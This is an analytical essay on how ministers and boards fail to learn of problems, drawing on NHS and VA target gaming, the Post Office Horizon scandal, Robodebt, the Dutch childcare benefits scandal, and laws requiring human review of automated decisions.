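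Ministers saw rapid improvement. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some were managing only about 40%. Once the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst service reached about 70%.

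Some of this was false. The number of calls answered should fall slightly with each later minute, but some services recorded many response times just under eight minutes and far fewer just over. Faster driving would have shortened all the times, so it could not explain a sudden drop at exactly eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

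Suppose an ambulance service aims to respond to emergency calls within eight minutes. Of 4,000 calls, it responds to 2,300 within seven minutes, 500 in the eighth minute and 450 in the ninth, so it meets the target for 70%. If a clerk changes 400 of the recorded times from the ninth minute to the eighth, the figure rises to 80%, though no patient gets help any sooner. A minister could tell this from real progress by plotting the times minute by minute, but not from the percentage alone.

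Some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, because the clock started at the door. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. The Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A consultant there estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

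In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Five of the cases had come to light only under outside pressure. Bevan and Hood complained that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was real, because the government had not audited the figures systematically. They did not conclude that all of it was invented, and patients' memories of how long they waited are imperfect too. They suspected a "Nelson's eye" game, named after the admiral who put his telescope to his blind eye, in which ministers wanted better reported figures and had little wish to check them.

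### The veterans' waiting lists

The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days of the date they asked for, and managers' bonuses depended partly on waiting times. A clerk could meet the target by finding the next free appointment, perhaps three months away, and entering that date as the one the veteran had asked for, so that the computer recorded no wait.

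Sam Foote, a doctor who had retired from the hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, took the story to the department's inspector general, Congress and the press. In May 2014 the inspector general checked a sample of 226 veterans who had sought a first appointment there. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, but the true average was 115. It had also reported that 43% waited more than 14 days, but 84% did. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official list.

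News reports had said that at least 40 veterans died while waiting. The inspector general later found clinically significant delays in the care of 28 patients, six of whom had died, but could not conclude that the delays caused the deaths. The falsification went well beyond Phoenix. In a national audit, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a date other than the one the veteran requested.

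Eric Shinseki, the department's secretary, resigned that month and said he had been "too trusting of some". He probably did not know Phoenix's real waiting times. But a senior official in the department had sent hospitals a memo in 2010 listing the tricks that schedulers used, and the inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. The department therefore had good reason to doubt the figures years before Foote spoke. It could have phoned a few hundred veterans and asked how long they had waited, much as Telangana's call centre asked farmers about their cheques.

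### The sub-postmasters' complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms are supposed to work even when figures are unreliable, because the people harmed by a mistake have a strong reason to report it. Britain's sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of the Post Office's more than 11,000 branches, reported mistakes for years. The Post Office held them liable under their contracts for losses.

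From about September 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, found that some Fujitsu employees already knew then that Horizon could show losses that had never happened (*Introduction* to the first volume of the inquiry's final report, 2025). Sub-postmasters began to complain almost at once. The Post Office insisted that the figures were right and used them until 2013 to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds, and thousands more were held responsible for money that had never gone missing. By the end of September 2026 over 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

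Sub-postmasters made these complaints to the organisation that was accusing them, and many remember the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Middle managers would also have found it hard to see a pattern. One bug found in 2010 affected up to 62 branches, so a manager responsible for 100 branches would on average have had fewer than one case. Somebody had to combine complaints from many branches to see the pattern, and people who assumed that sub-postmasters were careless or dishonest had no reason to try.

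The inquiry has not yet published its detailed findings on who knew what. Williams wrote in July that the five remaining volumes would come out together and were still some months away, partly because he must first warn the people he criticises and consider their replies (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). They had not appeared by the end of November, when Rowe reported on the separate criminal investigation (*Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). Williams has already found that some senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the first version of Horizon could produce errors.

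The fullest accounts so far of where the warnings stopped come from the parties to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. The table draws on closing speeches in the Inquiry's *17 December 2024* (2024) transcript. The first three rows give the account of counsel for Paula Vennells, who led the Post Office until 2019, and the last gives the Post Office's own admission.

| Warning | Who had it | What reached Vennells or the board |
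|---|---|---|
| The 2010 bug | The head of IT, by February 2011 | Vennells heard of it in May 2013 |
| Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing | Several managers, by January 2011 | The executive team heard that this was impossible |
| Auditors criticised the access that Fujitsu staff had to the system | The board, in May 2011 | Nobody explained that the access put branch accounts at risk |
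| A barrister's 2013 advice that a Fujitsu engineer was an unsafe witness | The legal department | The board did not receive the advice |

(The engineer's counsel replied that he had told the Post Office about faults and that its lawyers had never properly instructed him as an expert.)

On this account, the warnings stopped one or two levels below the top. Vennells's counsel argued that a chief executive with no background in computing was entitled to rely on her head of IT and her general counsel. Fujitsu's counsel named at least 70 people, including board members, at the Post Office and its former parent, Royal Mail, who knew of bugs, and asked the inquiry to infer that the main decision-makers probably knew too. Both lawyers had clients to defend, and Fujitsu's number covers about 25 years. A director who knew that Horizon had bugs, as all large systems do, did not necessarily know that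 bugs were producing false debts.

The Post Office's written *Closing Submissions* make a related distinction between what a company knows and what an individual director knows. The Court of Appeal held that the company knew there were serious problems with Horizon. The court could add together what all the employees knew because the company itself was the prosecutor. To criticise a particular director, an inquiry has to establish what that director knew, or could reasonably have found out by asking.

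### What the directors did not ask

Some directors said they did not know that the Post Office brought its own prosecutions. Alan Cook, managing director from 2006 to 2010, said he learned this in 2009, although counsel to the inquiry pointed to a letter he had signed in 2008 that seemed to make it clear. Vennells, who had worked there since 2007, said she found out in 2012. She agreed that such ignorance among senior people was "completely unacceptable". The Post Office blames poor briefing and unclear responsibilities, which is plausible, but any of these directors could have asked who decided to prosecute the people running their branches.

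By July 2013 the board had much more information. In an interim report, Second Sight, an investigation firm the Post Office had hired, said it had found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon, but it disclosed bugs and raised concerns about how the Post Office investigated and treated sub-postmasters. Staff had briefed Vennells beforehand that the bugs were a red herring.

Dame Sandra Dawson, who gave expert evidence on governance with Katy Steward at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *13 November 2024* (2024) hearing, said that directors had challenged how the report was produced but not the basic assumptions about Horizon. They were annoyed that the bugs had surprised them, and they asked about their liability. The general counsel, who was responsible for the review, was not in the room when the board discussed it. The Institute of Directors' *The Post Office Scandal* (2024)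 criticises successive boards over 20 years for a lack of curiosity and challenge.

Edward Henry, a barrister for some of the sub-postmasters, called the question of whether the board knew from the start "an irrelevant diversion" in a speech quoted in the BBC's *Paula Vennells laughed at on final day of Post Office inquiry*. That is fair for the people who went to prison, but the answer matters for preventing the next case. If the head of IT held back a warning, the board needed another source, such as a sub-postmaster among its members, which it has had since 2021. If directors had the warning and did not pursue it, more reports would have achieved little.

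### Why colleagues keep quiet

The Post Office told the inquiry that its junior employees had not felt able to take problems to their superiors. Psychologists have found the same reluctance where much less was at stake. In an experiment published in 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked students to tell another participant to phone home for either good or bad news. The students were less likely to say which kind of news it was when it was bad, though they had not caused it and hardly knew the person.

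Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) asked whether people hold back bad news out of sympathy or because of how they will look. Their participants had to tell someone that he had passed or failed a test. They took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when he could see them, but the delay disappeared when he could not. This suggests that a channel that hides the messenger could help bad news get through, although telling a stranger about a test is much easier than telling a minister that her policy is failing.

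Workplace studies are closer to the minister's problem but provide weaker evidence about causes. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one important concern they felt unable to raise with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and many thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample is too small to establish how common silence is, and the 85% includes anyone who had kept quiet even once.

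William Read (1962) tested something close to Tullock's claim that ambitious officials distort what they report. He asked 52 pairs of managers, each a superior and a subordinate, to rank the subordinate's problems at work. The more the subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed, especially when the subordinate did not trust the superior. The benefits minister's best-informed officials may well be those who most want promotion.

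A superior's behaviour seems to affect whether staff speak up. James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain and found that staff spoke up more to managers they considered open to ideas. But staff who already speak up may judge their managers more kindly, so the survey cannot prove that openness made them speak up.

Openness can also make an organisation look worse. Amy Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found the highest rates of detected errors in the best-run teams, which she had expected to make the fewest. An observer who did not know the error rates found that people in those units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses elsewhere feared blame. The sample is small, but a minister who rewards the regional office with the fewest reported errors may be rewarding the one whose staff are most afraid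 to report them.

Staff can have good reason to fear raising concerns. In September 2026 Lady Justice Thirlwall reported on the Countess of Chester Hospital, whose nurse Lucy Letby had been convicted of murdering seven babies. *Thirlwall Inquiry Report Published* (2026), a summary by Bond Turner, a law firm that represented families, says that doctors who raised concerns were themselves investigated. Mondaq's *Thirlwall Inquiry Report* adds that reporting systems left the board without the information it needed. Medical experts publicly disputed Letby's convictions in 2025, but managers had to respond to the doctors' warnings before anyone could know whether the warnings were right.

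### How aviation gets its reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

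The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a national programme for reporting incidents in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff may telephone the pilot for details. They then remove the names, return the part of the form that identifies the pilot, and publish what others can learn from the incident. The system has received more than two million reports.

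When the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it may still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and the pilot has had no violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Such protection can greatly increase reporting, as it did in Denmark. Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own mistakes until 2001, when parliament made reports confidential and, except in cases such as gross negligence, free of penalty. Controllers had filed 15 reports in the previous year and filed 980 in the first year of the new system. Many of the new reports concerned minor events that nobody had been reporting before, so it is fairer to compare reports of aircraft coming too close to each other. These rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The actual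 number of such cases is unlikely to have tripled in one year, so most had probably gone unreported before.

Neither country ran a trial, and a rise in reports does not show that accidents fell. Aviation also has advantages that a benefits agency lacks. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and an airline can learn from a near miss without knowing who was flying. If a caseworker reports that she wrongly refused a claim, someone has to reopen the file to pay the claimant, and the caseworker's name is in it. The minister therefore could not promise the caseworker anonymity, but could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, and could have someone other than their managers receive the reports.

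Such a scheme might have brought Horizon's faults to the board sooner. But the Post Office had more to lose from bad news than the FAA usually does from a pilot's report, because admitting that Horizon was unreliable threatened the convictions the Post Office had won and the money it had collected.

### Telling imposed ignorance from convenient ignorance

Some leaders are unaware of a problem because others kept the facts from them, like the senior NASA officials who did not know that engineers still opposed the Challenger launch. An inquiry can test a leader's claim that she was not told by finding out when a warning first reached her in words she could understand. The auditors' criticism of Fujitsu's access reached the Post Office's board in 2011, but a director without technical knowledge might not have seen that it cast doubt on the evidence against sub-postmasters.

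Documents from the time are better evidence of whether bad news reached the top than memories, which fade and tend to favour the person remembering. Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's general counsel from 2015 to 2019, refused to give oral evidence. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that Williams said he could still compare her written statement with the extensive documents from the period.

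A leader's response to a first warning is more revealing. In August 2013 Vennells read that the Post Office was looking for an independent expert on Horizon, and she asked in capital letters why it was moving away from Fujitsu. She was told that Fujitsu should not be verifying its own system. From then on she had reason to ask about the people already convicted on Fujitsu's evidence. An inquiry can check the files to see whether she asked, and what she did if the answer was unwelcome.

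The strongest sign that an organisation found it convenient not to know something is a record of its deciding not to find out. The Post Office considered an independent review of Horizon in March 2010 and decided against it, apparently because it might have had to disclose the results to defendants. In 2013 a barrister advising the company heard that someone had ordered minutes of a call about Horizon's faults to be destroyed, and he warned against it in writing. The officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme did something similar more quietly when they left unwelcome legal advice in draft. None of this proves that the chief executive knew, but it shows that someone below her understood what a proper answer might reveal.

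This method works best against people who write things down. Jackall's managers avoided guilty knowledge by never asking for details, and an inquiry into their firms might have found only targets and congratulations in the files. Investigators can still ask whether a check would have been easy and obvious. For example, the inspector general needed only 226 veterans' records to discover that Phoenix's figures were false.

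## Whether automating a decision puts it under leaders' control

The benefits minister could let software decide the claims so that she no longer depends on what her caseworkers tell her. Lawyers and programmers would turn the benefit rules into code, claimants would enter their details online, and the program would grant, reduce or stop payments without anyone reviewing the claim.

Automation would remove much of what earlier writers blamed for the loss of control. In Williamson's model, an order loses something at every link between the minister and the front line, but a program applies the same rule to every claim. It also doesn't need the shortcuts that Lipsky found welfare workers using to cope with their caseloads. It can record which data and which rule produced each decision, without the motives staff may have for keeping sketchy records. The minister could also test a stricter rule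 on last year's 5 million claims to see who would lose money before it took effect, which she could never do when 10,000 people decided the claims.

### Where the caseworker's discretion goes

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes two Dutch agencies that had automated much of their decision-making. Officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and decided that a girl needed less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that he could pay for his own education.

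Computers were first used in the mid-1960s to store information and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more detailed. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. Under a new law in 1986 the computer decided student applications alone, and a person looked at one only if the student objected. Speeding fines were automated in 1990. Until then a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could consider the circumstances. Afterwards a camera recorded the number plate and a computer sent a fixed fine.

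Bovens and Zouridis called the old agencies "street-level" bureaucracies. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials work through a computer that largely determines the outcome, and in a "system-level" bureaucracy nobody handles individual cases unless a citizen complains. They saw a gain in this, because software cannot be swayed by seeing that someone arrived by car, as an official might be. In theory, the law and its execution now matched almost exactly.

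But discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into code. Suppose a benefit depends on whether two people "live together". A caseworker interprets those words for one couple at a time, while a designer who defines them as "registered at the same address" interprets them for every couple in the country. The designers of the Dutch student grant system built in their own reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading.

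Linking databases involves similar choices. If the grant office takes incomes from the tax office, sharing one definition of income is efficient, but changing the definition changes who gets a grant. Bovens and Zouridis thought such decisions were political and that parliament should be able to check them. In the two Dutch cases, politicians had approved the budgets and the rule changes without ever openly debating whether they wanted the transformation.

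This could still be an improvement for the minister. Watching 50 designers is easier than watching 10,000 caseworkers, and the designers' choices are written down. But she probably can't read code, so she would need someone independent of the designers to tell her what they had chosen.

The argument fits large, centralised agencies that administer "if this, then that" laws best. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether it would hold for teaching, nursing or policing. They chose their two agencies to illustrate a trend, so the cases can't show how far it has gone. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the account to organisations that use data science to decide where to direct resources and interventions.

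Other researchers doubt that technology removes front-line discretion so completely. In 2015 the political scientist Aurélien Buffat distinguished a "curtailment" thesis from an "enablement" thesis. The curtailment thesis holds that compulsory fields and programmed rules leave staff little to decide. The enablement thesis holds that computers give staff and citizens information they can use in their own ways, and that managers still can't see everything. Buffat concluded that technology is only one of several influences on discretion. A caseworker who must choose "fit for work" or "unfit for work" from a menu can no longer write "fit on good days", but she still decides which box to tick. The two theses can therefore both be true of the same office, and the minister gains least control where the program's data depend on somebody's judgement.

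### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed almost no judgement from caseworkers. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

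The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch was only a reason to look further. Officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, online, for earnings up to five years old. If they did not reply, or if they confirmed the annual figure, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

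By law, the benefit depended on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. For simplicity, suppose the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First half, in work | Second half, on benefits |
|---|---|---|
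| What she earned | A$2,000 | nothing |
| What averaging assumed she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | none claimed | A$50 |

She was entitled to every dollar she received. The system would calculate that she had been overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and a 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$6,435. Truthfully confirming that she had earned A$26,000 that year would not help her. She would have avoided the debt only if her employer had reported the exact dates she worked, or if she could still find her payslips, which the department's website had told people to keep for six months.

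Uneven earnings are common among people on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

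### What Australian ministers and officials knew

The first legal warning came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, a separate ministry responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. More warnings followed for almost five years.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services doubted that the law allowed averaging | The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
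| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press and a national welfare organisation described false debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone proved nothing | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised, in draft, that averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
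| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a test case | Human Services recalculated the debt, hoping to end the case, and asked the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed that averaging could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, is the hardest person to judge. In February 2015 he signed a document advising him that the plan would need a change in the law. About five weeks later, a cabinet committee approved a version stating that no change was needed. The Royal Commission found that he should have asked why the advice had reversed, and that by not asking he allowed cabinet to be misled.

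The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) disagreed. It noted that the proposal was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio, and that the committee worked from summaries in meetings of four to six hours over several weeks. Ministers treated a department's sign-off as a guarantee. The report reasoned that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now understood better how the scheme complied with the law.

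The two bodies had somewhat different aims, since the second was looking for corruption and the first was also judging whether a minister had done his job. The Anti-Corruption Commission plausibly explains why a busy minister would miss the contradiction. But in the process it describes, his signature added no check, much as in Aghion and Tirole's model, where an overloaded superior approves whatever arrives.

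The same investigation found two officials corrupt and cleared the other four people it examined, including Morrison. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had misled officials at Social Services in 2015 by telling them the revised plan would not use averaging. Serena Wilson of Social Services had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The Ombudsman then reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available, and ministers cited this finding in response to critics for the next two years.

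Ministers knew a lot about the practical failures by then. In 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme. PwC never delivered its final report, but its presentation to the minister was about as damning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that an official had probably stopped the report because they feared the public would see it, and that nobody was trying to hide the facts from the minister.

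Ministers remained ignorant, or at least incurious, about whether the scheme was legal. The Royal Commission found that Christian Porter, who followed Morrison as social services minister, "could not rationally have been satisfied" that it was, and should at least have asked for any legal advice his department held. Bill Shorten read out this passage of the commission's report in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The judge who approved the first compensation settlement in 2021 thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

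Robodebt therefore consistently did what its designers intended, but the description cabinet had approved left out the central step. This supports Bovens and Zouridis's claim that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the people who design the system. The officials who wrote the proposal and the specifications had more influence over hundreds of thousands of debts than any caseworker could have had.

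### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands, where the tax office pays parents a childcare benefit. *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (NL Times, 2020) reports that from 2012 the office treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form wrongly or paying too little of their own share of the cost.

Parents lost their childcare benefit without learning why. Tens of thousands were wrongly accused, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A parliamentary committee called this treatment an "unprecedented injustice".

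A computer model helped choose whom to investigate by giving applications a risk score, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the staff who did the checking received no explanation of the scores, so they knew only that the model had rated an application as high-risk.

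What happened next depended on people and the law. Suppose a couple's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and they could prove that they had paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. If the benefit had been reduced in proportion to the €11,500 paid, they would have had to return about €420. The tax office would instead have reclaimed the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required this until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could have asked for less.

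Officials made matters worse by refusing payment plans to parents they labelled as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (Dutch News, 2024) describes a family whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000. The authorities took two daughters into care. Fraud teams also picked targets without the model. In 2014 one team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, wrote in 2017 that the office had acted wrongly in that case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

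*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blamed cabinet, parliament, officials and courts. It criticised the careless sharing of data and of unsubstantiated risk scores, but gave at least as much weight to laws that treated mistakes as fraud. It also found that the government counted on money from recovered benefits, which encouraged agencies to look for fraud where there was none.

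The software played a different part in each scandal. In the Netherlands, the strict recovery rule would still have ruined parents without the software, though perhaps fewer foreign ones. With the software but a proportionate rule, a wrongly suspected family might have lost only a few hundred euros. In Australia, the calculation itself was wrong, and staff had already used it by hand in a 2015 trial. Automation mattered there because it let the department go from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week.

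### How a program's mistakes differ from a caseworker's

Suppose the benefits minister's caseworkers get 2% of their 5 million claims wrong, each in his or her own way. That makes 100,000 errors with thousands of causes, and correcting one does little for the rest. If a program gets 2% wrong because of one bad rule, there are also 100,000 errors, but they all fall on the same kind of claimant and one correction fixes them all. (Caseworkers' errors can run in one direction too, as Lipsky's welfare offices show, but rarely so uniformly.)

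The program's mistake should also be easier to find. If a faulty rule affects one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 files has only about a one in ten chance of including a case. But a tester can invent a claimant who worked for half the year, enter the claimant's details and see whether the program produces a debt. Robodebt would have failed this test in minutes, but Human Services launched the online system without properly evaluating its trials or testing the screens on users.

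A caseworker looking at the woman's payslips would have noticed that they stopped halfway through the year. Robodebt removed most of the staff who might have caught this. Its designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the first letter, and managers told staff to send callers back to the website. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving front-line staff better ways to report problems and having senior officials spend some time in front-line jobs.

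Still, the public noticed within about four months of the full launch. The absence of caseworkers may have mattered more, because it left no one who could decline to raise an obviously false debt. Ministers worry about staff discretion, but it also lets staff stop a bad order from harming the person whose case they are handling.

Complaints also need different handling. When the tribunal cancelled a debt, Human Services treated the error as a problem with that person's file, although the same calculation had produced debts for many thousands of others. A minister who hears that a program has wronged one claimant should ask how many other claims were decided by the same rule, and the program's records should let someone answer within days.

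### Registers and audits

Ministers can only ask about systems they know exist. Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies publish their decision trees and that parliament review them. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them. An amendment to Australia's privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make decisions that significantly affect people.

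Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use, but the registers have large gaps. The UK made its register compulsory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register had only 33 records that January. The Netherlands opened its register in December 2022. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about AI in 2024, they reported 433 systems, but a leader who relied on the register would have found only 5% of them. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

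Audits are more detailed but cover fewer systems. In 2022 the same court examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. A register entry might not have exposed Robodebt, because "compares reported income with tax data" sounds harmless. Publishing the calculation would have helped much more, because any benefits lawyer could have tested it on the case of someone who worked for half a year.

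Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make this harder. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that generative AI uses at selected federal agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. Many such tools do office work, but some now handle individual cases. In a trial that the UK Home Office published in 2025, one tool summarised asylum interview transcripts and saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

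The original argument for automation applies poorly to such a tool. No designer wrote down a rule for what belongs in a summary, so there is no decision tree to publish, and summaries of two similar interviews may leave out different things. Testers can still run thousands of transcripts through the tool and count the mistakes. The UK's register covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, so someone first has to judge whether a summary has that much influence when an official makes the final decision.

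## Whether a person can check an automated decision

If a program recommends stopping a claimant's payment, an official can read the file before the money stops. Most laws on automated decisions rely on this kind of human review. The official can prevent harm only if the wrong decisions reach her and she recognises them as wrong. Giving her the legal power to overrule the program does not ensure that she will notice its mistakes.

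### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits minister in the EU would normally need such a law, and its safeguards would have to include at least the claimant's right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to challenge the decision.

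An agency could evade the word "solely" by paying an official to approve every recommendation and then claiming that a person had decided. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made one kind of evasion harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score it had calculated but kept the weighting secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

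The German court hearing her case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

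The judgment does not specify how often a person must depart from a score before it stops being decisive. Counting how often officials overrule the benefits program would not show whether its output is decisive, as Aghion and Tirole warned, because a program that officials almost never overrule may be right.

The EU may soon change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposal would turn the article from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi then welcomed a draft from the member states that appeared to drop this change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A later draft from the Council of the EU, which represents those states, would still let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October (Council of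 the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, so the existing Article 22 still applies (Society for Computers and Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets more specific requirements for human review of high-risk systems, which include many that assess people for benefits, loans or jobs. Developers must design these systems so that a reviewer can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated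 products such as medical devices.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. An earlier government had proposed abolishing it, and Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* criticised that plan. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell the person affected and let her obtain human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, and these limits would affect many disability claims. The act counts a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so decisions that someone approves without reading should still count as automated.

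The United States has no general federal equivalent. In April 2025 the White House budget office gave federal agencies a year to put safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses of AI, including human oversight and a way to appeal. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard, in both the White House's newer policy framework and state bills. California's privacy rules for businesses, which apply to automated decisions from January 2027, define human involvement unusually precisely. It counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

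### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that these policies let governments use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes, although most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. The requirement therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt.

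A human reviewer also gives the agency and its supplier someone to blame. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for each case and approves 9,600 automated decisions a year. One of them wrongly refuses a claim, and the claimant loses her home. The file names the reviewer, but not the people who bought the program or decided that ten minutes was enough. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", because that person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

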